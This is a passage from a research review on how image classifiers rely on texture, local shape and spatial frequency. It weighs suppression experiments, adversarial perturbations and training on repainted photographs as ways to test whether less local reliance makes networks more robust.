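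The remaining objection is that the people may have been nudged towards shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category. They may also have had trouble seeing the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the two cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kim and colleagues add that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The test therefore describes only about a quarter of their answers, on pictures unlike anything in training. The networks do prefer texture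 on those pictures, but the size of the preference depends heavily on how the experimenter builds and scores the pictures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet pictures, 50 in each of 16 categories, and four changes:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
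- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths fur but mostly preserves the edge of an ear.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

They checked that these changes worked roughly as intended. On a scale where the original picture scores 1, the filter reduced two measures of texture to 0.55 and 0.49 and two measures of shape to 0.74 and 0.86. The 6 × 6 shuffle left the texture measures at 1 and cut the shape measures to 0.21 and 0.15.

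Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then picked one of 16 written names or a button marked "not clear". Using written names avoids the problem with the icons. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category more than 50% probability. The table shows accuracy on the changed pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

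| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
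| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ViT, DeiT, Swin and this version of CLIP are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional. All of them lost the most performance when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in training, which changed the score under the finer shuffle by 34 points.

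Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the modern recipe includes blanking out rectangles and pasting pieces of one picture into another, which both resemble shuffling. The 50% threshold also makes the losses look bigger. When the researchers took the highest-scoring category as the answer instead, standard ResNet-50 scored 36% rather than 28% under the finer shuffle, and modern ResNet-50 scored 67% rather than 62%.

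The standard ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues used also differs somewhat from the networks Geirhos and colleagues tested. Burgert and colleagues trained it on crops of at least 30% of the picture, while the usual recipe allows crops as small as 8%. Hermann and colleagues found that texture bias falls as the smallest crop gets larger, so this setting may explain some of the disagreement between the two groups.

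### How large a structure the network needs

On a picture 224 pixels wide, the coarse shuffle leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, and the fine shuffle leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide. Standard ResNet-50 works on the larger pieces but fails on the smaller ones, which suggests it needs structures between 37 and 75 pixels wide, roughly the size of a cat's head or a wheel. This range is inferred from the two shuffles, and Burgert and colleagues did not measure it.

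The lower limit is weak, because a shuffle also cuts through structures smaller than its pieces. With a k × k grid, a square w pixels wide, placed at random in the picture, stays in one piece with probability

((224 − kw) / (224 − w))².

For a 33-pixel square, this is 43% with the coarse grid and 2% with the fine one. Hardly any of the patches used by a 33-pixel BagNet would stay intact after the fine shuffle, so the model might fail as badly as ResNet-50 did, even though it uses no structure larger than 33 pixels. Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few dozen pixels".

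Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet, which might themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing only the seams of a shuffled picture, two pixels wide, over the unshuffled original. On a 4 × 4 grid, with 56-pixel pieces, standard ResNet-50 scored 0.81 with the seams and 0.55 with the full shuffle. On an 8 × 8 grid, with 28-pixel pieces, it scored 0.54 and 0.07, so the seams alone account for nearly half of the loss on the finer grid. They account for about two thirds of it for the ResNet-50 with modern training, and much less for ConvNeXtV2 (0.91 with seams, 0.35 with the shuffle). Seams also interrupt real contours, so not all of the loss they cause is an artefact. The main experiment had no such control for its 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, but 28% is probably too low an estimate of what the network can do with small pieces.

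The choice of pictures raises another doubt. Apart from some additions in three categories, Burgert and colleagues picked the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures may contain several strong cues at once, so losing one may have little effect. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 24% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, which barely changed the result for local shape. It kept 62% under the texture filter, so the loss from weakened texture nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%. The finer categories probably explain part of this increase, since telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on the coat. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of categories. The class-by-class results do not include the coarse shuffle, so the upper limit of 75 pixels comes only from the easy pictures.

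### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object to the comparison itself. If a shuffle destroys more information about the category than a filter does, accuracy will fall further under the shuffle, whichever cue the network prefers. The measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their image changes cannot rule this out. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measures but leaves its subject as recognisable as before.

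Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate how much category information each change removes. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and find the combinations of these that best separate the 16 categories in the unchanged pictures. They then calculate

J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

for the unchanged and the changed pictures. Their index of damage is 1 − J_changed / J_unchanged, which is 0 if the categories remain equally distinct. For texture they used Gaussian blur at many strengths, and for shape a smooth warping of the picture, which leaves no seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure they rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the ranking of Burgert and colleagues.

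This is a fair criticism of comparing a shuffle with a filter, but the new result also has problems. Gaussian blur softens contours as well as textures such as fur. At the setting for which Jiang and colleagues report details, it reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.57, while the bilateral filter left that measure at 0.86. Networks that rely on crisp edges, such as the outline of an ear, would therefore also do badly under blur. The damage index may be unreliable too, because the researchers fitted its measurements to the same 800 pictures they used to calculate it. With up to 512 dimensions for 800 pictures, the unchanged categories may look more distinct than they are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the changes, networks and measurements they used.

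The two studies do not settle whether networks rely more on texture or on local shape. Their results are more consistent about the size of the features that networks use. Warping moves the parts of an object around but preserves much of the fine detail within each part, and convolutional networks tolerated it better than they tolerated blur.

### Whether "local shape" refutes local reliance

Burgert and colleagues' paper counts against the narrow idea that networks recognise a cat by its fur and little else. A network like that would lose far more than 20% of its accuracy when a filter smooths the fur. The paper's title, though, reads like a refutation of the broader idea that networks depend on local patterns.

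The claim that classifiers rely on local patterns is broader than a claim about texture, because it covers local shapes such as an ear as well as textures such as fur. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when each picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it can classify most of these pictures without the overall arrangement. Replacing "texture" with "local shape" mostly renames the local pattern, but the correction is still useful because a method that removes fine texture and keeps contours would leave the dependence on local patterns in place.

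The coarse shuffle cannot show that a network ignores global shape, however, because people kept 97% of their accuracy on the same pictures and are not thought to ignore it. With only 16 categories, a single intact part, such as a head, is often enough to identify the object. The standard network differs from people in its poor performance on small pieces, where it kept 28% of its accuracy and people kept 76% of theirs. People may do better there because they can mentally reassemble the pieces, or because they need less information to recognise an object. In either case, the gap is evidence that the network needs its local patterns intact, but only weak evidence about how it uses global shape.

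Suppression tests measure how much a network depends on a cue in the current test images. A network can depend on a reliable cue, such as the shape of an ear, so these results don't show that the patterns are brittle.

### Medical and satellite images

How much a classifier relies on each cue depends on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same basic recipe on five medical and five satellite collections, and compared the results with five collections of everyday photographs. Because the collections have different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original pictures as 1.

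On everyday photographs, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most. The satellite networks depended less on shape and lost much more accuracy when the filter weakened texture. This makes sense for categories such as farmland and housing, which are repeated patterns. The satellite networks also lost accuracy without colour.

The medical networks varied more. Removing colour hurt most of them, though chest X-rays have no colour to remove. The filter did moderate harm on tissue slides and blood cells but very little on skin lesions and retinas. In several of these tasks, doctors look for colour or texture, so a method that removes it to favour shape could remove the information needed for a diagnosis.

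Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the satellite results somewhat towards shape, with up to 20% less loss when texture or colour was suppressed, but the overall pattern remained. A texture bias measured on images of cats and elephants is therefore a poor predictor of which features a network will use in another field.

### Newer models and language

CLIP comes closest to people among the networks in Burgert and colleagues' table, and they suggest this is because it trained on pictures with text. The table supports this explanation only weakly. DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels without text, kept 73% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, against CLIP's 76%. CLIP also trained on far more pictures, which could explain its lead equally well. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CLIP kept 85% under blur and 86% under warping, but a newer version of DeiT kept 93% under blur.

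*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing image encoders trained with and without guidance from language. On small cue-conflict pictures, the ordinary encoders relied mostly on texture, while the language-guided ones relied markedly more on shape. Other kinds of training can also increase shape bias. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that learn to generate pictures relied much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks did, although the results differed greatly between object categories. Both papers measure bias on cue-conflict pictures, so their results have the weaknesses already described.

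Kim and colleagues replaced those pictures with 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them recognisable mainly by shape (such as an hourglass) and half mainly by texture (such as brain coral). Each image contains only one cue, and the score depends on how high the right category ranks among all the network's categories. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they recognise texture better but still recognise many shapes. The 17-point gap is hard to interpret because the shapes and textures come from different categories.

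There appears to be no published suppression test of the large vision-language models of 2026. The nearest measurement is in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which scores how closely 45 models, including the GPT-5 and Gemini families, match people on four tasks about Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as one whole. GPT-5.5 scored between 0.56 and 0.80 on the four tasks. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.32, so a newer model does not necessarily match people more closely. These tasks test whether a model joins elements into a whole when asked about them, not how much accuracy it would lose on a photograph of a cat if the ears, fur or outline were missing.

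## Fine detail that people do not notice

Besides cues that people can see, such as fur and ears, networks use detail so faint that people overlook it. Tiny changes to a picture can reverse a network's answer. Recent work finds shortcuts in broad, smooth patterns too, not just in fine detail.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across a picture. If vertical stripes fade smoothly from black to white and back twelve times across the picture, their frequency is 12. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so the finest stripes it can show alternate between black and white at every pixel and have a frequency of 16.

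Any picture is a sum of stripe patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the low frequencies give a brown shape on a green background. The high frequencies add the hairs and blades of grass, but also the sharpness of the cow's outline, so high frequency is not the same as texture. Fine detail counts as a local pattern because it is visible in a small patch, while seeing a broad stripe takes more of the picture.

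The power of a pattern in a photograph falls roughly with the square of its frequency, as Jo and Bengio (2017) note in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. Fine detail is therefore faint, but a filter can isolate it. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a limit and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes those below a limit and leaves mostly edges and grain.

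### Networks that miss the detail when it is gone

Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. For one they removed all frequencies above 11, and for the other they removed a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every picture. The objects stayed easy to recognise, although the researchers judged this by eye and did not test it on people. They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and measured its error on all of them:

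| Training pictures | Error on originals | Error without fine detail | Error without a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine detail | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Without a random tenth | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained without fine detail did almost as well on the original images as the network trained on them. The detail is therefore hardly necessary for the task, but a network trained with it made over four times as many errors when it was removed. Extra depth helped little. The gap between the best and worst test sets was 20 points for a 92-layer network and 18 points for the 200-layer network.

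Jo and Bengio take this as evidence that networks learn surface statistics of a dataset rather than concepts. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that cutting off frequencies abruptly leaves faint ripples around edges, and a network that has never seen such ripples may misclassify images that contain them. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, which fits either explanation. Jo and Bengio doubt that this training taught the network anything more than to tolerate those particular filters.

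*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone, although these versions look nearly blank to a person. The network misclassified the low-frequency versions, which look almost the same as the originals. The researchers selected these examples, and their other results show that networks depend heavily on low frequencies. Networks trained only on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77% on ordinary test pictures, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained only on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%.

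That comparison puts high frequencies at a disadvantage, because the ordinary test pictures also contained low frequencies that those networks had never seen. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered both the training and the test pictures. On ImageNet, one network reached over 30% accuracy from pictures that looked like simple blobs of colour, and another reached about 50% from high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people. Faint detail therefore carries a lot of information about the label.

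### Why removing detail helps with blur and hurts with fog

If networks rely on fragile detail, removing it should make them more robust. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 behind a low-pass filter and comparing it with a standard one on damaged ImageNet pictures:

| Test pictures | Standard | Behind a low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% |
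| Pixelation | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Average of 12 kinds of damage | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The filter's effect depends on which frequencies the damage changes. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, so a network that never received them loses little accuracy. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it swamps the high ones, where a photograph's signal is weak. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies, the only ones the filtered network receives. The filter raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across the twelve kinds of damage but lowered it by 5.4 points on undamaged pictures.

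Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although this training should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, which hold most of a photograph's content.

Training with more varied distortions worked better than removing a band of frequencies. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of distortions to the training pictures, raised average accuracy on the damaged ImageNet pictures to 58.8% and slightly improved accuracy on undamaged ones.

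### How many tiny changes add up

Fog and blur are accidents, while an adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses. A linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds, is enough to show why such a change can be invisible and still decisive. It multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

A positive score s means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δᵢ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The score then changes by

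Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ|.

The attacker reaches this limit by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative.

For a picture of 150,528 numbers, with an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε at 4/255 (four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the largest shift is

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4.

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, it gives a picture with a score of −1.2 a 23% probability of being a cat. The attack raises the score to about 1.2 and the probability to about 76%, although no pixel has visibly changed.

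Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001 and the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, the typical shift is ε√(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.006. The deliberately chosen perturbation is nearly 400 times as effective, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

For a small enough change to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. The one-step attack from the panda example uses this approximation. Its effect comes from thousands of small contributions all over the picture, whereas the sufficient subsets contain only a few pixels and an adversarial patch concentrates the change in one place.

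The derivation also doesn't require the perturbation to be fine-grained. The perturbation follows the signs of the weights, so it is smooth if neighbouring weights have the same sign. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a normally trained network were spread over all frequencies, so they had much more fine detail than photographs do. Perturbations against a network trained to resist attacks were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are.

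Removing high frequencies is therefore a poor defence, since an attacker can use the frequencies that remain. For this reason, Yin and colleagues argue that JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence, shouldn't be expected to stop a determined attacker. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing its first-layer filters. With ε at about 8/255, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

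### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the lesson. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average error L on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average error after the worst permitted change to each picture:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it in a loop:

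1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture a small step in the direction that raises the network's error, and cut back any change larger than ε. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch, with a fresh attack on the updated network.

In Wang, Wu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 40.3% but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 85.6% to 70.7%. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 3.8%. These figures are from 2019 and cover one short training recipe, but *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes a drop in accuracy on clean pictures as common. Adversarial training can also weaken a network against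 damage it was not trained for. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 73% on foggy pictures, compared with 90% for the standard network.

A linear classifier trained for the worst case should ignore inputs that predict the label only weakly. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let μᵢ be the average of y · xᵢ, which measures how well the input xᵢ predicts the label. On average, xᵢ adds wᵢμᵢ to the evidence for the right answer, and the attacker can subtract up to ε|wᵢ|. If |μᵢ| is below ε, the attacker can subtract more than xᵢ adds, whatever its weight.

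Such inputs can still predict the label well when combined. Suppose 10,000 numbers each average 1/255 in cats and −1/255 in dogs, and vary independently with a standard deviation of about 10/255. Any one of them is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum is on average ten standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so it classifies practically every picture correctly. With ε = 4/255, an attacker can move each average to 3/255 on the wrong side of zero, which makes the sum practically always wrong. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so no real pattern is this clean, but the example shows how a cue can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse.

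### The argument that adversarial examples are features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets are full of such cues. A robust feature, in their terms, still predicts the label after the worst permitted change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can remove or reverse its link to the label. The argument has three premises:

- Ordinary datasets contain useful features that are non-robust.
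- Standard training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so networks learn robust and non-robust features alike.
- An attacker who makes a small change to a picture can reverse the non-robust features, and with them the network's answer.

If these findings hold, real patterns that a network learns from the data can make it vulnerable, just as poor learning can.

To test the premises, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbation matches the label. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and chose another category, such as "cat". They perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then relabelled it "cat". To a person, the pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

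| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. The bottom row is the most informative because learning the visible objects would hurt the network's score. If every training image of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set "cats" and score below chance. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations, which the network learned even though the visible object also predicted the training label.

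Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, making training pictures that keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. To make each one, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until that network responded internally to it in nearly the same way as to a given training picture. A network trained on these pictures by the standard method had considerable resistance to attacks, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

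The theory also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, because the two networks learned similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often.

The definition of a non-robust feature covers any feature that a small change can reverse, including one spread over the whole picture, so the experiments don't show that these features are small or fine-grained. They support the idea that networks depend on patterns people don't notice, but they give weaker support to the first claim, which is about local patterns.

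### Objections and replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects other researchers' comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Three of the comments test specific points in the paper's argument, and Ilyas and colleagues reply to each in the same discussion.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures, so they apparently contain no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbations of this kind "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, but reply that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use such features. They add that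 their theory predicts a new network will learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations in the random-label set also carry a little robust information about the new label, so part of the 63.3% could come from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe this leakage as small, and it can't easily explain the fixed-label result, where the robust features point to the wrong category.

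*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) objects to how Ilyas and colleagues define such features. Adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this. They answer that if the perturbations had changed only useless parts, networks trained on the perturbed pictures would have failed on ordinary ones, and they did not. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the definition alone suggests. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they credit the comments with refining their understanding, for instance by making some non-robust features visible.

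People may be able to see these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most images they did well above chance. But they were choosing from a list of labels and knew they were guessing a machine's answer, so they might not notice the patterns unprompted.

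### Shortcuts at any frequency

A network learns whichever cue separates the categories most easily, at any frequency, so high-frequency detail should not be equated with shortcuts, even though it is often faint and easy to disturb. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, made four artificial datasets, each with one category that contained only a single band of frequencies. ResNet-18 learned that category first in all four, even when the band was the highest. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

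Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues then looked in ten ImageNet categories for "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular category. They removed one frequency at a time from a category's pictures and measured how much the network's error rose. They then removed all but the 5% of frequencies that mattered most from every test picture and ran the network again. If the network still recognises the category, and also assigns many other pictures to it, those frequencies are acting as a shortcut.

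ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras from only 5% of the frequencies in the pictures, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras. After training on stylised pictures, which discourage the use of texture, it recognised only 6% of zebras this way. However, it recognised 98% of Siamese cats from the 5% of frequencies used for that class, and labelled 55% of all other pictures as Siamese cats. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues identify this as a shortcut based on shape. A vision transformer responded to some of the same frequencies, so the effect isn't limited to convolutional networks.

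It is less clear that these frequency shortcuts cause failures elsewhere. The researchers tested this on drawings, sculptures and toys of related categories, with horses in place of zebras. ResNet-18 labelled only 3% of the horses "zebra", which the researchers count as a failure to learn the animal's shape. But a lack of stripes is a good reason not to call a horse a zebra. The researchers also report that tabby cats did better than average because they share a shape with Siamese cats, but their table shows better-than-average results for tabby cats in only one of the six networks.

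In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that shortcuts need not be high-frequency. They studied tasks in which repeated fine patterns define the category: classifying tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces, and detecting AI-generated images. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to split each picture into components from coarse to fine. They then removed more and more components from one end, in both the training and the test pictures, and trained a new network at each stage. To see what a trained network relied on, they removed single components from the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

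Networks for these tasks relied mostly on a few of the lowest components, which carry effects such as shading and camera artifacts. Removing those components raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures by up to 10%, because the networks had made too little use of the information in the finer detail. On CIFAR-10, where objects have distinctive shapes, the gain was only 0.6%.

The benefit was larger under changed conditions. Fog lowered the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The researchers added the fog before they removed the low frequencies, so the filter also removed much of the fog, which may explain part of the gain. Tests with real photographs avoid this problem. The researchers trained a network on objects against four kinds of background, such as grass and rock, and tested it on another kind. Removing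 low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one such test and 4% in another.

Removing the lowest-frequency components affected large pretrained models differently. On ground surfaces, it improved DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, by up to 1.5%, while its much larger successor DINOv3 stayed about the same. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply, which shows that it relies heavily on low frequencies. This doesn't meet the researchers' definition of a shortcut, which requires accuracy to improve when those frequencies are removed. On tissue slides, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88% without the lowest-frequency components, close to the 90% of a specialist model more than ten times its size.

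These results are a problem for any method that assumes fine detail should be discarded. In images of fabrics or tissue slides, averaging the colours within each region could remove the useful information and leave the shortcut.

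## Whether less local reliance makes classifiers more robust

The second claim is that classifiers fail in fog, on drawings or under attack because they depend on local patterns. If that is true, a network that depends less on these patterns should fail less often.

Researchers have tested whether less local reliance makes classifiers more robust in two ways. Some keep the architecture fixed, change the training so that the network relies more on shape, and measure its robustness. Others compare many trained networks to see whether those with more shape bias are also more robust. The first method gives better evidence because it is an intervention, but training that makes a network use less texture usually changes other things too. The second gives only a correlation, which other differences between the networks can create or hide.

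### Training on repainted photographs

The main evidence for the claim came from Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. A cat keeps most of its outline, but its fur may take on the brushstrokes of a landscape, so texture no longer indicates the label. A BagNet using patches 9 pixels wide had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on repainted pictures, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them.

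Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in four ways. The table gives their results, along with shape-bias figures from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Error on ImageNet-C is scaled so that AlexNet's is 100, and lower is better. Object detection, which also requires locating the objects, is scored out of 100.

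| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 81.4% | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 20.5% | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Training on both kinds of picture reduced the network's error on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, although it had not been trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain to the network's greater reliance on shape, which rain or noise disturbs less than texture.

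The table fits that explanation poorly. The network trained only on repainted pictures had by far the strongest shape bias, but on average it was no more robust than the ordinary one. It did better on noise and worse on three of the four kinds of blur. The network in the bottom row, which Geirhos and colleagues call Shape-ResNet, was more accurate and more robust than the ordinary network but had no more shape bias. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it learned better shape features but that its last layer gives them little weight. If so, shape could still have contributed to the gain, but shape bias would be a poor measure of that contribution.

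### Separating repainting from shape

Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also makes the training pictures far more varied, and variety alone can make a network more robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects. They used a neural network to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet categories into black-and-white edge drawings, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture without adding a painted style.

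They then trained several networks, first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. One kind was an equal blend of an ordinary photograph and a repainted edge drawing, which adds style but leaves the original texture visible. The table shows their ResNet-50 results. All five networks scored 86% to 87% on undamaged pictures. The shuffled pictures are cut into 16 pieces and put in random order, so a network that scores high on them can classify pictures using local patterns.

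| Altered training pictures | Shuffled pictures | Shape answers on 400 cue-conflict pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 65 | 58.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 46.0% | 141 | 78.2% |
| Edge drawings | 34.5% | 164 | 52.2% |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 25.7% | 209 | 72.3% |
| Blend of photograph and repainted edges | 66.4% | 102 | 78.1% |

The network trained on edge drawings followed shape more than the one trained on repainted photographs and was worse at classifying shuffled pieces. Yet it was less robust than the ordinary network. The network trained on blends kept much of its ability to classify shuffled pieces and was as robust as the one trained on repainted photographs. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern in three other network designs. With 200 categories, adding edge drawings to repainted photographs again increased the number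 of shape answers but lowered accuracy on damaged pictures from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles produce the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

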